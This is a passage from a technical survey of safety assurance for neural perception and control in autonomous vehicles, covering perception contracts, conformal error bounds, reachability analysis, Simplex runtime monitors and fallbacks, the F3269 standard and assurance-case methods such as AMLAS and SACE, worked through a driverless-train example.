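Li and colleagues applied contracts to a vision system that guides a simulated aircraft to a runway from 2.3 km away. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and tries to prove that the aircraft stays in a narrowing corridor. When the proof fails, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the conditions with the largest errors, and tries again.

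After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of conditions in which the proof succeeded. It excluded some cases with near-normal daylight and the sun roughly 14 to 23 degrees from the runway, because glare hid the runway points. In dimmer daylight, sun from the same angle improved the image. An operator could use a set of conditions like this to define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may operate. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) develops this use further.

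The team also tested a drone that flies through a series of gates:

| | Aircraft landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of estimates within the bound | 90% | 70% |
| Measured share | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe simulated runs in the approved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe simulated runs in other conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm evidently separates good conditions from bad ones. But the safety theorem requires every estimate to fall within the bound, and a target of 90% or 70% is well short of that. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates fell within the bound. The other 410 fell outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. One landing left the region calculated in the proof but stayed inside the safe corridor.

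The evidence for a safe landing comes partly from the proof and partly from the simulations. All 30 runs succeeded, but at 95% confidence that result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

The vehicle can also use a contract while moving, by working backwards from the reported range to the possible true ranges. A report of 120 m means the van is between 105 and 135 m away, and the planner can act on the most dangerous value, 105 m. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated cruise control. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system was unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33, and those journeys took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to errors outside the learned bounds.

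### Deriving a bound from past errors

The 15 m bound has to come from somewhere. Conformal prediction derives one from recorded errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. For 95% confidence, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Record 199 calibration runs towards obstacles at known distances, and note the largest range error in each.
2. Sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest.
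3. Calculate (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190, and use the 190th smallest error as the bound.

The reasoning depends only on how the errors rank. If the next run is like the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 190th smallest calibration error only if it takes one of the ten highest places, which has a probability of 10 ÷ 200 = 5%.

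For N runs and an accepted failure probability α, the errors are sorted from smallest to largest, and the bound is the error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If this rank is greater than N, there are too few runs to give a finite bound. A 95% confidence level requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest error recorded.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. With 199 runs, the true figure for any one set usually lies between about 92% and 98%.

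A failure probability of 5% is also high for a railway. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 is obstructed and the error exceeds the bound on 5% of approaches to an obstacle. The error would then exceed the bound at about 1 crossing in 20,000, or once every 200 days for a train that passes 100 crossings a day. Most of these errors might cause no collision, since only an overestimate near the braking limit is dangerous. Reducing the failure probability to 1 in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 runs.

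A single bound for the whole run applies the worst error everywhere. Engineers can instead calculate a separate bound for each moment. They then need all the bounds to hold together, and the usual method is to share out the 5%. With 100 time steps:

- Failure probability for each step: 5% ÷ 100 = 0.05%
- Condition for a finite bound: (N + 1) × 0.0005 ≥ 1
- Smallest number of runs: N = 1,999

Each bound is then the largest error at that step in 1,999 runs. This method, called a union bound, is valid even if errors at different steps are related. But it is often too cautious, because a run with a large error at one step is likely to have one at the next, and the method counts these as separate failures.

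### When past runs stop being representative

The ranking argument requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any result. Successive images from one approach are not exchangeable, because an error in one usually persists in the next. The procedure above therefore counts whole runs and could not use 199 images from a single approach instead.

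A change of season can break the assumption. Suppose that low sun affects 2% of calibration runs and always makes the error exceed the bound, and that the error also exceeds the bound in 3% of the other runs. The overall failure rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%, as intended. If low sun affects half of all winter runs, the rate rises to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.03 = 51.5%, even though the network and the bound have not changed.

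New cameras, retrained networks and unfamiliar crossings can have a similar effect. The bound itself can too, if it leads engineers to change the controller. If they calibrate with a train that brakes at 105 m and then make it brake at 120 m, it will approach obstacles differently and take different images. Geng and colleagues avoid this by collecting their data with the controller they intend to verify. They also design the bounds on one set of runs and calculate them on another, because a design tuned to a set of runs will fit those runs unusually well.

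### Reachability analysis

Once the bound on perception error is known, reachability analysis calculates every state the system could enter. It starts with a set of possible states and moves the whole set forward in steps. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed.

Suppose the train is between 108 and 110 m from the van and is not yet braking. A tenth of a second later, it is between 106.9 and 108.9 m away. With an error of up to 15 m, the reported range at the start could be anything from 93 to 125 m. This spans the 120 m limit, so the planner might brake or carry on, and the analysis has to follow both branches.

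Exact sets of reachable states quickly become too complicated to calculate, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes that include some states the train can never reach. These extra states cannot make an unsafe system look safe, but they grow in number from step to step and can make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe.

Smaller error bounds reduce the excess. Geng and colleagues observe that the size of the error often depends on where the vehicle is. For the train, the 15 m bound might come from errors at 200 m, while the error near 105 m never exceeds 6 m. The braking limit depends only on the second figure, so it would fall from 120 m to 111 m.

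Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and take each run's largest error within each region. They split the 5% failure probability between the regions, so each of seven regions gets a much larger share than each of 100 time steps would. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries by repeatedly combining and varying the best solutions so far. It gives more weight to regions that the vehicle visits often and to errors early in a run, since these have more time to grow.

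### Mountain Car and the small racing car

The team tested the method on two systems, with 4,000 runs for each. Mountain Car is a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates its position from an image. The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 LiDAR measurements per scan. For comparison, the team used an existing method whose bounds vary with time:

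| System and type of bound | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, by time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets were 21% smaller than those of the older method but took about five times as long to calculate. With only two regions, they were much larger. For the racing car, the difference in size was only 0.5%. More usefully, the car's proven minimum distance from the walls rose from 19.82 cm to 20.95 cm.

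Two of the coverage figures are slightly below the 95% target, which is within normal variation for calibration sets and tests of this size.

The racing car shows why branches are a problem. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, so whenever the estimate could have either sign, the analysis splits in two. Over 50 steps, that could produce up to 2⁵⁰ branches, or about a million billion. Geng and colleagues therefore group branches whose sets lie close together and enclose each group in one larger set. The limit on the number of branches has a large effect:

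| Maximum branches | Proven distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 500 | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

Merging branches keeps the proof valid, because the merged set contains all the original ones. But if one branch has the train 60 m from the van and another has it 100 m away, the merged set also includes every distance in between. Above 100 branches, more computing no longer improved the clearance, because the car passes closest to the wall before the branches have multiplied much.

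Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to represent poor conditions that were absent from the network's training data, but the calibration runs contained the same blur. The experiment therefore shows that the method can produce a valid bound for a network working outside its training conditions, but not that the bound remains valid if conditions change after calibration.

### Verifying the network and the rules together

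A perception contract treats the network as a black box, while another approach analyses the network's internal calculations together with the rules that use its output. Manas and colleagues describe a method by Manginas and colleagues that translates the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. Joining the circuit to the network produces a single calculation from pixels to decision.

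The program then replaces each pixel value with an interval, such as 0.50 to 0.52, and calculates the lowest and highest result of every operation. If the lowest final result still leads to braking, no change to the image within those intervals can prevent braking.

The intervals can be much too wide. Suppose that small changes to an image leave the probability that an object is a van, v, between 0.7 and 0.9, and the probability that it is on the track, t, between 0.6 and 0.8. The train brakes if the probability of "a van on the track, or something else on the track" exceeds 0.5. Treating v and t as independent, the circuit calculates v × t + (1 − v) × t:

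- Lowest result by intervals: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Highest result by intervals: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.96
- True range: 0.6 to 0.8, because the expression always equals t

The train would brake in every case, but the program cannot prove it because its lowest result, 0.48, is below the limit. That result uses a v of 0.7 in the first term and a v of 0.9 in the second, but v cannot have both values at once. An engineer would simplify this small formula by hand, but the problem recurs in every layer of a network.

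An exact answer would avoid the looseness, but finding one is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Manginas and colleagues accept looser answers to handle larger systems. Manas and colleagues' summary gives no figures for how large these systems are or how loose the answers become. Li and colleagues considered the perception software for their aircraft and drone to be well beyond what tools for verifying neural networks could handle in 2023.

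This kind of proof is also narrower than a contract. It shows that small changes to one image do not alter the network's decision, but not that the decision is correct, so a network that misses the van in the original image and in every slightly altered copy still passes.

### TaxiNet and the probability of leaving the runway

TaxiNet is a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues analyzed it in a closed loop, where each steering command affects the next image. Li and colleagues explain that this analysis divides the possible states into a limited number of categories and gives each transition a probability. It then uses only the system's requirement and the parts of the system other than the network to derive the weakest assumption about the network under which the whole system meets that requirement.

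An invented example shows how this works. Divide the runway into left, centre and right strips, and suppose that the network reports the aircraft's position with these probabilities:

| True position | Reports "left" | Reports "centre" | Reports "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Centre | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Right | 1% | 2% | 97% |

After a report of "left", the aircraft moves one strip to the right, and after "right" it moves one to the left. If it is in the left strip and the network reports "right", it leaves the runway. The risk over 100 steps, starting in the centre, is:

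- Probability of being in an outer strip at a given step: 2%
- Probability of a report of the opposite side there: 1%
- Probability of leaving the runway per step: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002
- Over 100 steps: about 2%

The network is at least 97% accurate in every strip, yet the aircraft leaves the runway on about one journey in 50. If the requirement is one in 1,000, engineers can work backwards to find the error rate the network must meet. With its other errors unchanged, it may report the opposite side at most about once in 2,000 images from an outer strip. Engineers can test this assumption, which applies to any network they might install.

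The model treats the errors in successive images as independent, which is far too optimistic if the same glare affects several images. Suppose half of the wrong reports made in the centre strip recur in the next image. The first wrong report moves the aircraft into an outer strip, and the second moves it off the runway. The risk of leaving the runway over 100 steps is then about 60%.

### What the proof assumes

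A successful proof would establish that in 95% of approaches the train stops before it reaches the van. It would cover every combination of errors within the bound, not only those that happen to occur in a test drive. This is the method's main advantage, and it holds even if nobody understands how the network works.

The rest of the model must also be right. The calculation uses a speed of 40 km/h and braking of 0.7 m/s². At 42 km/h, the train needs about 115 m to stop, so a 2 km/h speed error uses up as much distance as a 10 m range error. The proof also fails if wet rails weaken the brakes, even when every range is within its bound. The model of the small racing car similarly assumes that the tyres never slip.

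The proof also assumes that the van has the right symbol and that the detector reports it in time. Engineers have to establish both separately.

Finally, the calibration runs have to represent the train's operating conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs and proves a safety guarantee, then separately uses data from the deployment site to check whether the guarantee still applies there. For a railway, this would mean remeasuring range errors on each new line and in each season, ideally before a train relies on the old bound.

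## Handing control to a simpler safe controller

When an assumption behind a safety proof fails, the train needs some other protection. Engineers can add a runtime monitor that watches for such failures and passes control to a fallback controller, which does less than the main controller but is simple enough to verify.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and credit Sha (2001) with the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity". On the train, the architecture would have four parts:

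- The main controller is capable but unverified. It includes the neural perception system and the planner.
- The runtime monitor checks, say, ten times a second whether the main controller may stay in charge.
- The fallback controller applies the brakes until the train stops.
- The switch connects one of the two controllers to the motor and brakes.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The main controller can propose any action, but its commands reach the brakes only while the monitor's conditions hold. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch instead of the neural network, which is more realistic because those three components can be small.

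### When to switch

The monitor must hand control to the fallback before the system is in danger, while the fallback can still keep it safe from its present state. Because the monitor checks the system only at intervals, it must also allow for the worst the main controller could do before the next check.

Suppose the worst the planner can do is accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second. With the brakes and the delay from the earlier example, the limit works out as follows:

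- Distance covered before the next check: 1.1 m
- Speed at the next check: 11.11 + 0.05 = 11.16 m/s
- Stopping distance from that speed: 11.16 × 1.5 + 11.16² ÷ (2 × 0.7) = 105.7 m
- Smallest distance at which the planner may stay in charge: 1.1 + 105.7 = 106.8 m

With the 15 m range error from the perception contract, the monitor has to switch at a reported range of about 122 m.

The condition must also hold for obstacles that the train hasn't seen yet. If a bend hides the crossing until the train is 90 m away, the fallback cannot stop the train in time from 40 km/h, however quickly the monitor reacts. The train can stop within 90 m only from about 37 km/h or less, so the monitor should enforce that limit before the train enters the bend, even though the crossing may be clear.

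For more complicated vehicles, engineers can calculate in advance, or while the vehicle is moving, the set of states from which the fallback works. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), sets calculated in advance need little computing on the vehicle but tend to be too cautious, while sets calculated on the move are less cautious but need more computing. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) takes the second approach. Its monitor calculates the region the vehicle could reach over a short period, and switches to the fallback if that region touches an obstacle or one that another vehicle could reach.

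Both approaches normally need a verified fallback, which can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes this requirement by checking commands while the system operates, so that a faulty fallback does not make the system unsafe. In a case with four aircraft required to stay 1,500 feet apart, this version also overrode the main controller much less than the original design. However, the vehicle has to do more computing during operation, and it needs a stored safe plan in case a check does not finish in time.

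### Switching and shielding

Switching replaces the main controller, whereas shielding leaves it in charge and blocks or alters individual actions. The shields here act on commands, unlike those described earlier, which acted on a detector's labels. Suppose the van is 130 m away and the planner commands 50 km/h, a speed from which the train needs 159 m to stop. A shield could block that command and let the planner continue at 40 km/h. At 107 m, braking is the only safe action left, so shielding and switching have the same effect.

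Shielding disrupts the journey less than switching controllers, but it makes sense only if the main controller is still basically sound. If the camera has failed, correcting one command at a time leaves a planner that can't see in control. Zheng and colleagues suggest using a shield for isolated violations and switching to the simpler controller when the main controller's assumptions no longer hold.

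### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it is right 99.99% of the time when nothing is wrong, it still raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one stops the train for two minutes, the railway loses 7.2 minutes of every hour, or 12% of its running time, which very few railways would accept.

An obvious remedy is to switch only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the improvement would be enormous:

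- Probability that three given checks all raise a false alarm: (1 ÷ 10,000)³ = 1 in a trillion
- False stops per hour: 36,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.000000036
- Time between false stops: about 28 million hours, or 3,200 years

However, errors often persist from one image to the next, as they did for the taxiing aircraft. Suppose that one in ten of the 3.6 false alarms an hour comes from glare on wet rails that also triggers the next two checks. The train then makes 0.36 false stops an hour, or one about every three hours. That is a tenth as many as before, but still far more than one in 3,200 years. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur.

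The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and in that time the train travels 2.2 m, almost half of its 5 m margin. The delay can also be longer. If the monitor detects a real obstacle in nine checks out of ten, the probability of three detections in a row at the first attempt is only 0.9³ = 0.73. Otherwise, the handover is delayed until a later run of three alarms.

### Safety and availability

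DARPA objected that frequent fallbacks keep a system from doing its job. False alarms cause some of these fallbacks, and a cautious monitor causes others by switching to the simpler controller in states that the main controller could have handled.

Returning control causes further delay. Suppose the fallback takes over at 106 m and slows the train slightly. The stopping distance soon falls below the distance to the van, so a simple monitor would return control to the planner. If the planner then accelerates, the monitor switches back to the fallback, and the train jerks as control passes back and forth. Engineers call this chattering and can prevent it by requiring a larger margin before returning control, or by keeping the fallback in charge for a minimum time, called the dwell time.

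*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) shows the drawbacks this can have. In tests, the architecture kept a vehicle within 0.9 m of its path, as required, and the researchers then ran it on a real Husky, a wheeled robot. But the calculated safe region was smaller than necessary and the dwell time was 12.45 seconds, so the high-performance controller had control for less time than it could have. A false alarm that made a train brake for 12.45 seconds would slow it from 40 km/h to less than 9 km/h.

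The reachability analysis, though cautious, did not cover some worst cases that sharp turns produced. The vehicle still met its requirement, but the analysis had not guaranteed that it would.

### RusTReach: choosing a safe target instead of switching

Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, try to avoid using the fallback by keeping the main controller safe. A symbolic planner finds a route for a small drone as a series of waypoints, and a neural network flies the drone from one to the next. The network trained in an environment without obstacles, so by itself it may cut a corner and hit a wall.

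RusTReach, the team's software, intervenes every tenth of a second:

1. It places five candidate targets on the line between the previous waypoint and the next one.
2. Starting with the candidate closest to the next waypoint, it calculates where the drone could be over the next second if the network flew towards that target.
3. It selects the first candidate for which this region touches no obstacle.
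4. If every candidate fails, it reports that the drone needs outside help.

The team simulated 1,000 journeys through a neighbourhood the network had not seen in training, first with fixed obstacles and then with obstacles crossing the drone's path at 0.5 m/s. They ran the software on a small Jetson Nano computer. A journey failed if the drone crashed, ran out of time or found no safe target:

| Method | Failures, fixed obstacles | Failures, moving obstacles | Mean journey time, fixed | Mean journey time, moving |
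|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying straight to each waypoint | 33.8% | 57.0% | 13.5 s | 12.9 s |
| Earlier method with a learned safety monitor | 0.4% | 16.3% | 30.5 s | 40.2 s |
| RusTReach, assuming constant control | 0.1% | 14.9% | 18.0 s | 18.9 s |
| RusTReach, predicting the network's control | 0.0% | 6.6% | 18.0 s | 19.7 s |

The earlier method encloses all the drone's possible future positions in a circle, which is often much too large, so the drone takes longer and sometimes gets stuck near obstacles. RusTReach uses a more precise calculation, which improved both safety and availability. It was about 1.7 times as fast with fixed obstacles and about twice as fast with moving ones. It took 8 to 11 milliseconds on average to select a target and never missed its 100-millisecond deadline.

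The results do not guarantee safety. To save time, the software computes the network's command only at the centre of each calculated region, although the network's output might differ near the edge. The horizon is also only one second, and a drone that is free of collisions for that second can still be heading into a position from which it cannot escape. The Simplex switching condition is meant to exclude this. The train would need a horizon of over 17 seconds, the time it takes to stop. In 6.6% of journeys with moving obstacles, the drone failed without a verified fallback to take over.

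Potteiger and colleagues also gave the software the obstacles' positions and the drone's exact state, so the experiment tests decisions made with correct information rather than with a detector's output.

### NeuroSymLand: finding somewhere to land

A drone that gives up its mission usually has to land, and it may have to choose a landing site from camera images. Qian and colleagues' rule-based system, NeuroSymLand, chooses sites this way. A small neural network assigns a class such as grass, water or person to every part of the image, and the system stores the class probabilities in its scene graph. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of rules that depend on context: a construction zone with a crane is unsafe, and so is a school or station during operating hours.

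A language model drafted the rules before deployment, and experts tested and corrected them. No language model runs during flight. The drone checks each site over several consecutive images and rejects it if the rules find a hazard in any image, or if the site's shape or position changes suddenly between images. A single false alarm can therefore rule out a good site, but this matters little if there are other good sites nearby.

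Qian and colleagues compared the system with four others in 72 simulated scenes. An assessment succeeded if the chosen point lay inside an area that people had marked as safe. For the successful cases, the team also measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in the image:

| System | Safe choices, of 72 | Median clearance (pixels) | Clearance that 80% of safe choices reached (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
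| NeuroSymLand | 61 | 120 | 28 |
| NeuroSymLand with plain true-or-false rules | 58 | 105 | 41 |
| PEACE (segmentation guided by text prompts) | 57 | 84 | 42 |
| SegOpticalFlow (segmentation and image motion) | 53 | 159 | 51 |
| SafeUAV (learned depth and safe areas) | 47 | 74 | 18 |
| LLMExplain (vision-language model) | 37 | 52 | 13 |

NeuroSymLand made safe choices most often, but it beat PEACE by only four scenes, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the vision-language model is much clearer. NeuroSymLand's tightest choices were closer to obstacles than those of PEACE, perhaps because it succeeded in some harder scenes.

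On a Jetson Orin Nano, processing one image took 1.04 seconds, of which the rules took 0.02. A hovering drone can wait that long, but the train would travel 11.6 m in that time. Qian and colleagues evaluated only the choice of site and have not yet connected the system to flight control.

Most of the failures came from the neural network. In one scene, it labelled the paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paved area, and the rules then worked correctly on those wrong labels.

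### A fallback that shares the faulty perception

The same problem can defeat a Simplex architecture even when the fallback controller works perfectly. Suppose the monitor uses the same LiDAR software as the planner, and the software reports the van 15 m too far away. If the engineers have not allowed for this error, the monitor switches to the fallback controller at a reported range of 106.8 m, when the van is actually 91.8 m away. The train needs 104.9 m to stop, so it hits the van at √(2 × 0.7 × 13.1) = 4.3 m/s, or about 15 km/h. If the software misses the van altogether, the monitor never switches.

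The monitor and the fallback can need different amounts of perception, so it helps to consider them separately. The train's fallback needs almost none, because the brakes work whether or not anyone can see the van. Only the decision to brake depends on perception. A drone that has to find a landing site also needs perception for its fallback. A car is in between, since it can stop in its lane without seeing much but needs a clear view to pull over.

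Engineers should therefore prefer a fallback that needs little perception, and give the monitor a source of information that the planner doesn't use. Radar could expose the 15 m error, as in the earlier sensor comparison, unless the same cause makes both sensors fail. If the monitor has only the LiDAR, checking the van's motion will not help, because the reported range still falls by the correct 1.1 m every tenth of a second.

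### What counts as a safe state

Braking makes a good fallback for a train because a stationary train is usually safe. Other systems have no equivalent, and even a stopped train can be in the wrong place:

| System | Possible fallback | When the fallback is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Brake to a stop | In a burning tunnel, or on the crossing itself |
| Car | Stop in its lane | On a motorway with fast traffic behind |
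| Small drone | Hover, then land | When the battery is low or people are below |
| Passenger aircraft | Keep flying on a simple autopilot and divert | When terrain or traffic lies ahead |
| Power grid | Keep supplying at cautious, fixed settings | When demand changes or a line fails |

The train's fallback controller can finish its job within 20 seconds by stopping the train. An aircraft's fallback may have to fly for an hour through changing weather and then land. A grid's fallback has no natural point at which its job is done, and cutting the supply to protect equipment could endanger a hospital. The longer the fallback has to run, the more it must be able to do, and the harder it is to keep it simple enough to verify. A safe state can also be temporary, such as hovering until the battery runs down, so the fallback needs a plan for what to do next.

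### The aircraft standard F3269

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has turned the Simplex idea into a standard for aircraft, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) replaced a first edition from 2017. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones, and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual practice of showing before certification that each component is reliable. The standard has its own names for the parts:

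| F3269 term | Role | Equivalent on the train |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Unverified component | Neural perception and planner |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Comparison of LiDAR with radar |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects the source of control | Check that the train can still stop |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Braking to a stop |
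| RTA switch | Passes on the selected output | Link to the motor and brakes |

ASTM defines a safe state as one within acceptable limits, which leaves designers to set the limits for each aircraft. A recovery function may be "fail safe" or "fail functional", and an aircraft that has to stay in the air needs some recovery functions that are fail functional. A person can act as the recovery function, or as the complex function that the monitor supervises.

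The input manager partly addresses the problem of shared perception. Unverified data must not go directly to the monitor or the recovery function, so the input manager first compares independent measurements with each other, using known models of how they should behave.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who include the chair of the working group that revised the ASTM standard, explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. If an error in the complex function could be catastrophic, these three parts must meet the strictest level. In return, ASTM expects that manufacturers will be able to update the complex function after certification with few other changes, and to use commercial components whose source code they cannot obtain.

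The other requirement is coverage. Wherever the complex function is meant to operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the system safe. Designers have to close any gap in coverage or prohibit operation there.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard to neural networks. It claims that a network may still contain surprises but that the architecture prevents them from affecting safety. This follows only if the monitor detects every dangerous surprise. A monitor could plausibly do this for a network that steers, because a simple program can check whether the aircraft is leaving its permitted area. For a network that detects obstacles, the monitor would have to detect, for example, a van that the network missed. A monitor that can do this is itself a perception system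 and needs the strictest assurance. Where no such monitor exists, the coverage rule requires the designer to find another source of evidence, such as a sensor beside the crossing, or not to use the network there.

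## The assurance case

A sensor beside the crossing, a bound on range errors and a verified fallback each deal with part of the risk. Before the train runs without a driver, someone has to argue that together they deal with enough of it. An assurance case sets out that argument, and engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. It has five kinds of component, shown here for the train's brakes:

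- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the brakes stop the train within 105 m".
- Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as the results of 50 test stops, all shorter than 105 m.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the test train had the same brakes and load as the trains in service.
- Context states where the claim applies, such as on level track at up to 40 km/h.
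- An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not support, such as that maintenance will keep the brakes as good as they were in the tests.

Most safety arguments are inductive, so the conclusion can be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, if all 50 stops took place on dry rails, the results are accurate but are weak evidence of how well the brakes will work in a wet autumn. A reviewer therefore has to examine the reasoning as well as the test results. Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with arrows leading from the top claim down to the evidence, which makes unsupported claims easy to see.

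### Why a checklist is not enough

In an assurance case, a team that made 50 test stops has to explain why those stops show that the train is safe on a particular line. A compliance checklist only records whether the team carried out prescribed steps, so the team could tick the box for stops on either wet or dry rails.

Checklists are quick and easy to compare, and they work well for familiar equipment such as door locks. They work less well for neural perception because nobody knows a list of steps that would make a detector safe. In *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the international standards body ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. It concentrates instead on helping each project build its own argument. The drawback is that an assurance case depends on judgement, so two competent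 assessors can disagree about it.

### AMLAS: the case for one network

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part of the case that concerns a machine-learning component. The method comes from the University of York and mainly suits networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. It has six stages:

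1. Scoping. The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, without mentioning networks or metrics. For the train, one might be to identify every vehicle on the crossing before it is 105 m away. If another component that uses no machine learning does part of the job, the network may have less to achieve.
2. Safety requirements. The team translates these into measurable performance and robustness. For a pedestrian detector, the guidance suggests locating a person within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. Experts or simulations then check that a component meeting these figures would make the system safe.
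3. Data. The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The train would need images taken from the height of its own camera, including some with low sun.
4. Learning. Developers choose a type of network, train it, test it on the internal set and record the reasons for their decisions.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the network on data the developers have not seen, or prove properties of it. Every requirement needs at least one such check.
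6. Deployment. The team installs the network, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios, and shows that it can detect and tolerate the errors the network is likely to make.

At each stage, the team also fills in a template for the corresponding part of the argument. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the detector misses vans in low sun, the team may need to collect more data or change the requirement.

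The translation in the second stage is particularly difficult. A network's accuracy does not measure risk directly, because some errors matter more than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, though both count as one error. They are also wary of proofs about pixels, because knowing that a network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 reveals little about how well it works in rain.

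AMLAS leaves others to develop some important claims, including that the test environment represents the real one and that a mathematical model used in a proof represents the actual network. It also assumes that the requirements allocated to the component were right, an assumption that the assurance case for the whole train has to support.

### SACE: the case for the whole system

York's companion method deals with the whole vehicle and its surroundings. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide version 1.1 of a method that first appeared in 2022. The 2022 version has eight stages, which would apply to the train roughly as follows:

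| Stage | At the level crossing |
|---|---|
| Operating context | Describe the line, its weather, its speeds and the people and vehicles that use the crossing |
| Hazardous scenarios | Identify dangerous situations, such as a van stuck on the track beyond a bend |
| Safe operating concept | Decide what the train must do, such as slow to 37 km/h before that bend |
| Safety requirements | Divide this behaviour into requirements for perception, planning and braking |
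| Design | Show that the chosen design can meet the requirements, using AMLAS for the neural network |
| Hazardous failures | Look for failures the design introduces, such as a shared clock that displaces objects from both sensors |
| Operation outside the context | Show that the train reacts safely if fog arrives or it leaves the approved line |
| Verification | Collect evidence that the finished train meets its requirements |

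The early stages matter because even a perfect detector cannot make up for a scenario that developers overlooked. If nobody thinks of the bend, every later stage can succeed and the train will still approach it too fast. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for railway systems that exist only as concepts, so that developers can judge whether a design is feasible before they invest heavily in it.

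### UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Three documents for vehicle developers set out parts of this approach as requirements or formal guidance. The two from ISO apply only to road vehicles, though a railway could use their methods.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance and supporting infrastructure. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause contains a requirement and a set of "prompt elements", which are topics the developer must consider. The standard is therefore partly a checklist that helps people find gaps in an argument. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects developers to add their own topics.

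UL 4600 does not specify how safe a vehicle must be. The Robot Report noted that the first edition sets no pass-or-fail criteria and prescribes no technology. A developer could therefore meet the standard with or without symbolic checks.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a train's camera may work perfectly and still fail to show a van against low sun. ISO calls such shortcomings functional insufficiencies and leaves ordinary faults to ISO 26262. Developers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, set criteria for acceptable remaining risk, change or restrict the function where necessary, and evaluate known and unknown scenarios. The low-sun hazard is unknown until someone tests the train in those conditions. Adding a radar or lowering the speed limit may then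 reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

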